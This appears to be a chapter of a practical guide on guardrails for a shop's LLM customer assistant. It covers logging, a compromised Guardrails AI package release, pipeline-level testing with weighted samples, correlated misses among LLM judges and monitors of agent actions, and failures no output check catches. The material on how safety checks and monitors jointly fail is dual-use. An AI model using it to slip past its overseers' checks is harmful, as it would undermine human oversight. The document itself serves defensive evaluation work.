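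Logs often leave the shop's own systems. NVIDIA says that since version 0.22.0, NeMo's newer engine can export logs, traces and metrics through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. *OpenInference Guardrails Instrumentation*, a package on PyPI, lets developers send records of Guardrails AI runs to a collector such as Arize Phoenix. Developers should check what text these records contain before sending them to another company. They can also turn off NeMo's anonymous usage reporting by setting `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_NO_USAGE_STATS=1`.

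For counting and debugging, the shop can do without the text:

```json
{
  "request": "8f31c2",
  "check": "only-shop-email",
  "verdict": "fail",
  "span": [68, 86],
  "action": "fix",
  "duration_ms": 1
}
```

This record shows which check failed, where it failed and what the program did, but not whose address it was. Staff still need some full replies to find out how often the checks are wrong. The shop can keep a random sample of replies in separate storage that few people can open, and delete each reply after labelling it. Masking the sample with the same detector gives less protection than it seems to, because any address the detector missed in the reply will also stay visible in the sample.

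### Depending on a supplier

A guardrail library runs inside the service it protects, often on a server that holds the access keys for the language model and the customer database. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public index most Python developers use to install packages. According to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) is consistent with this timing, since its update from about 8:05 p.m. Pacific reports the quarantine.

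SafeDep, a security company, recovered the package and found 15 added lines in a file that Python runs whenever a program imports the library. On Linux, which most servers use, they downloaded and ran a second program from the attacker's domain. Scanning the installation would not have caught this, because nothing happened until the import. SafeDep could not recover the second program. Google's open-source security team reports in *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, that the package steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages. The same campaign hit more than 170 JavaScript packages.

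Guardrails AI saw no requests from the malicious version to its own systems and found no evidence that user data had left through them. This does little to reassure anyone who ran the package, because it contacted the attacker's domain instead. The company advises those users, in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. It also cancelled all keys for its validator hub on 13 May, so even customers who had never installed 0.10.1 needed new ones.

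Pinning the version to 0.10.0 would have kept the malicious code out, but not every service running. The quarantine made all versions unavailable on PyPI, so a shop starting a new server that evening could not have installed the safe version from there. The advisory directed users to GitHub instead. Keeping a private copy of every package avoids both problems. SafeDep also promotes its own tool, which can stop developers from installing brand-new releases. Waiting is sensible, since a one-day delay would have been enough here.

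The validators need the same care. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347*, versions of the library up to 0.6.7 ran a script chosen by the validator's publisher during installation, without proper checks, so anyone who could publish a validator on the hub could run code on the computers of people who installed it. Moving validators to PyPI replaces that installer, but developers still have to trust whoever publishes the package.

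Suppliers can also withdraw a service. In July 2024, Guardrails AI (2024) began previewing free hosted models for its most popular validators, with response times under a second. The company has since shut them down, on 6 August 2026 according to both its remote inference page and its guide to version 0.11.0, which explains the move. AI Engineer's profile of the company, which a conference organiser last checked against company sources on 28 August, gives the date as 25 August. The earlier date is better supported because it comes from the company itself, although a late extension could explain the difference.

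Both dates have passed, so developers who used the hosted models now have to run them locally, with `use_local=True`, or on their own server, with its address in `validation_endpoint`. Running them locally keeps customers' messages on the shop's machines, but a model that answered in under a second on the hosted service might take tens of seconds on a server without a graphics card. A validator that still calls the old servers will probably fail on every answer, and if the shop has set it to fail open, customers will keep receiving unchecked answers.

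## Testing the whole pipeline and finding what it misses

The shop may know how often each check is wrong and still not know how many bad answers its customers receive. An answer can go through several checks, a repair and a retry, and any of these can fix an earlier mistake or add a new one. Tests of single checks miss these effects. For example, OpenAI recommends evaluating one stage at a time with the evaluation tool described earlier, which helps developers find a weak detector but doesn't include retries or repairs.

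NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a tool that tests complete configurations on a curated set of conversations. An LLM judge decides whether each result complies with the developer's policies, with some manual validation. NVIDIA reports that the first layer of guardrails raised the detection of violations from 75% to 83%, and further layers brought it close to 99%. The shop's questions differ from the curated ones, so it can't assume similar rates and has to test on real requests.

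### A month of real answers

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions in a month, and the program retries each flagged answer once. The test then has five steps:

1. Sort the requests by how they ended. Here, 8,650 answers passed at the first attempt, 1,170 passed after a retry, and 180 failed twice, so those customers went to staff.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, for example 300, 200 and 100.
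3. Give the labellers the whole conversation, the customer's order and the shop's current rules, but hide the checks' verdicts.
4. Have them mark each answer as good or bad and name the type of fault.
5. Scale the results up to the size of each group.

In step 3, labellers need the current rules because the retrieved passage may be wrong. If they compared the answers only with that passage, they would repeat the grounding check and make the same mistakes.

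Suppose they find 4 bad answers among the 300 and 6 among the 200, and judge that 70 of the 100 blocked answers were good. Each answer in the first sample represents 28.8 answers (8,650 ÷ 300), each retried one represents 5.85, and each blocked one represents 1.8. The shop therefore delivered about 4 × 28.8 + 6 × 5.85 = 150 bad answers out of 9,820, a residual failure rate of 1.5%. It also blocked about 126 good answers.

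Dividing the 10 bad answers by the 500 delivered answers in the sample would give 2%, which is too high because retried answers make up 40% of the sample but only 12% of deliveries. This kind of overestimate can be much larger. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) deliberately sampled many risky passages from a set of translations, and a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the sample. After weighting, the estimate for the whole set was 2.9%.

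The shop should break its results down by type of fault:

| Type of fault | Bad answers delivered | Good answers blocked | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or field value | 29 | 4 | 300 |
| Personal data | None found | 32 | 150 |
| Statement about policy | 98 | 90 | 900 |
| Question not answered | 23 | No check | No check |

In the breakdown, the grounding check causes most of the retries and wrongful blocks, yet most of the bad answers that get through are still about policy. The last row covers a fault that none of the shop's checks looks for, so writing 0 there would suggest that a check had run and found nothing. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* similarly shows a missing score as a dash. It also treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. The shop should likewise record its model, policy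 and threshold versions with each month's table.

### Why the passed answers need labels

Labeling only the flagged answers, many of which staff have to read anyway, leads to an overestimate of recall. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study overestimates a test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, if it gives the definitive examination only to patients who test positive.

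*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the same proportions hold for everyone, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones have the disease, so the scan detects about 57% of cases.

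That correction depends heavily on the five cases behind normal scans. The 95% interval for 5 out of 40 is about 5% to 26%, which would put the scan's recall between 39% and 75%. The shop has the same problem. It found four bad answers among 300 that passed at the first attempt, an estimated rate of 1.3%, but the interval is 0.5% to 3.4%.

Complaints can't replace the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. Across Pinterest's policies, this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A customer who believes a wrong answer from the shop has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the refund.

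Pinterest draws a new sample every day and makes better use of its labelling budget by choosing risky and widely viewed items more often. A risk score affects an item's chance of selection but never its label, and every item has some chance. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of that chance, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about models' stated confidence, which can help divide outputs into groups for sampling even when it is badly calibrated.

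Labellers' mistakes distort the measured rate just as a detector's do, and when bad answers are rare, false alarms distort it more than misses do. If 1.5% of the shop's answers are bad, and the labellers recognise 90% of these but wrongly mark 1% of the good ones, the measured rate is 1.35% + 0.99%, or about 2.3%. The shop can remove most of this error by having a second person review every answer marked bad, which takes little work because there are only a few.

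Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling and checks its labels against the majority vote of three people. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut costs more than tenfold. The shop should be more cautious about this approach, because if its grounding check is an LLM judge, a similar model doing the labelling would probably pass many of the bad answers the judge passed, and the estimated residual failure rate would be too low.

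### What zero bad answers in 300 means

The labellers found no leaked personal data among the 300 answers that passed at the first attempt. If 1% of such answers contained a leak, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. A rate of 1% would mean about 86 leaks a month among 8,650 answers.

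*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the general rule, which medical researchers use for side effects that never occurred in a trial. With no events among *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a leak rate above 0.1% would therefore require 3,000 labelled answers with no leaks. The review also advises asking how thorough the search for side effects was. If the shop's labellers would notice only 80% of leaks, the limit after 300 answers with no leaks found rises from 1% to 1.25%.

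A nightly program can compare every delivered message with the shop's customer database and list the messages that contain another customer's address or phone number. This won't prevent leaks, but it finds ones that a monthly sample would probably miss.

### Checks that miss the same answers

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same answers, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. For miss rates *a* and *b*, the joint rate is

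*P*(both miss) = *ab* + φ √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

where φ is the correlation between the misses. With 50 bad answers and φ = 0, 2 get through. With φ = 0.43, between 5 and 6 get through, and with φ = 1, 10 do.

The value 0.43 comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, and is the median for pairs of LLM judges under the stricter of two counting rules. Yang tested checks on the proposed actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text patterns and the others were LLM judges. These are the results for 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, under the more lenient rule:

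| Pair | Missed alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying worked for the first pair but underestimated the two judges' joint misses almost fivefold. Yang concludes only that the data showed no correlation between the patterns and the judges, not that they are independent. The patterns also had an advantage, because their developers had tuned them on some of the test cases and added rules after seeing others. The patterns missed 53% of the cases about cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written for.

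Improving one check may not improve the pipeline. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern check's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter rule. But the new patterns caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

The two counting rules differ in how they treat actions that a check refers to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The shop should therefore separately count the answers that go to staff and check whether staff corrected them.

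Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of texts and asked whether the first implied the second, the same question that an entailment check answers. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. For *k* judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

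*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so judges would probably share fewer errors on a policy as clear as the shop's.

Newer and better models can still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

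Pérez Colomé reports that Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose phone number Gemini gave out, had the same problem with ChatGPT. A pipeline that used one model to confirm the other's answer might have approved his number. Both models may have relied on the same web page, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the number was correct.

A test set can have the same weakness. In OpenAI's hallucination example, GPT-4o wrote most of the policies, the test conversations and the labels, and then judged the answers. If it misread a rule the same way when writing the labels and when judging the answers, the test would count its wrong verdict as correct.

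The shop can measure the overlap on its own labelled answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the grounding detector from the threshold example missed 6 of 40 bad answers. Suppose a second check misses 8 of the same 40. If the errors were independent, about 1.2 answers would escape both. If the shop finds that 5 escape both, the second check catches only 1 of the 6 that the first missed, so a different kind of check would help more. These figures don't apply to people who deliberately try to get past the checks, because they look for the cases the checks miss.

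### Failures that pass every check

All the shop's output checks work from the same answer and the same documents. When the fault lies outside these, every check can miss it, however good each one is:

| Failure | Example | Control outside the output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid field, wrong value | The reply gives order 20261105, which exists, but the customer means 20261150 | The program takes the order number from the customer's selection |
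| Outdated source | "You have 30 days", from a policy that the shop has since replaced | An owner and an expiry date for each document |
| Wrong source | "You have 60 days", from the policy for trade customers | A search limited to documents for this type of customer |
| Omitted exception | "You have 30 days to return a purchase" | A returns form that looks up the item |
| True sentences that mislead together | "We accept returns within 30 days. Your jacket arrived ten days ago." | Test readers who say what they would do next |
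| Real citation that doesn't support the point | "We refund damaged sale items", with a link to a returns policy that never mentions damage | An editor who opens every link before the shop approves a standard answer |
| Harm over several turns | A €10 voucher in each of ten replies | A limit per customer in the voucher system |
| Action before the check | The assistant pays a refund, and a check then blocks its message | A permission check before the payment |

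A wrong order number is easy to prevent because the program already has the right one. If the customer has two orders, the program can prompt them to choose one. Checking the number against the list of all orders wouldn't help, since both numbers are on it.

When a document's expiry date passes, the search step should stop fetching it, so that the assistant declines to answer until the owner has confirmed or replaced the text. This will sometimes block correct answers, but the owner will hear that the document has expired. To check for wrong sources, the developers can list 100 common questions with the right document for each and count how often the search step finds it. This test needs no model-written answers, so the developers can run it after every change to the documents.

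Omitted exceptions are harder to detect because a grounding check tests what the answer contains. The developers could also have a judge look for missing exceptions, but it would have to identify which ones matter to this customer. Someone who bought a full-price coat doesn't need the rule about sale items. The returns form can't correct a misleading answer, but it can look up the purchase and refuse a sale item before the customer pays for postage.

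Both sentences about the jacket are true, so a check that scores each sentence separately will pass them. A customer will still wrongly conclude that they can return the jacket. Readers who don't know the policy are good at finding such problems. The shop can show them a sample of conversations, ask "What would you do now?" and compare their answers with what the policy allows.

A false citation can pass a grounding check that compares the answer with all the retrieved documents together. Suppose an answer says that damaged sale items can be refunded, which an old staff note supports, but links to the public policy. The claim has support and the link works, but a customer who opens it finds nothing about damage. An editor can catch this in the shop's standard answers. For answers written on the spot, the program should create the link from the passage that the check matched instead of using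 the model's link.

Vouchers can add up without anyone intending it. Suppose a customer reports ten small faults in an order, and the assistant offers €10 for each in separate replies. Every offer is within its limit per reply, so only a system that keeps a running total can stop the next one. Replies also have to be checked together to catch personal details that identify someone only in combination.

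Checking the text is too late if the assistant has already acted. The shop can require the program to verify the order, the amount and the customer's right to a refund, and to hold the payment until the accompanying message has passed its checks. Larger refunds can wait for a member of staff to approve them.

### Three incidents

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger advice about bereavement fares that contradicted the page it linked to. According to the law firm Lerners, the passenger didn't open the page. A grounding check that used this page as its source would probably have stopped the answer. If the chatbot had worked from an older document that allowed late claims, a check against that document would have passed the answer.

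CTV News reports that the tribunal found the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Regular tests would help a company argue that it had taken care, but a small random sample could easily miss an error like this one. If one question in 1,000 concerns bereavement fares, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. Companies should separately sample rare subjects where errors would be costly.

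In the Munich case over Google's search summaries, none of the cited sources connected the two publishers to scams, so a check that compared each claim with its cited sources should have caught the error. Matching names and keywords might not have, because a page can mention a publisher and a scam without connecting them. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, but according to Heaton, the court rejected this, so showing real citations didn't protect Google from liability. Human review before publication would be safer for accusations against named companies.

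The Singapore food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses in marketing emails, in the country's first reported data breach related to AI. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, attributes the leak to a bad AI prompt and reports that the emails went out in batches of 1,000 customers. Jungco (2026), in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails*, adds that the company had not adequately tested the AI-generated code it used.

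A personal-data check on the model's output would probably have passed the code, because a mailing program normally fetches addresses from a database when it runs. The company needed to test what the code did. A trial mailing to a few staff accounts could have revealed the fault before any customer received an email. If someone had inspected the first batch before the program sent the second, the leak might have stopped at about 1,000 addresses.
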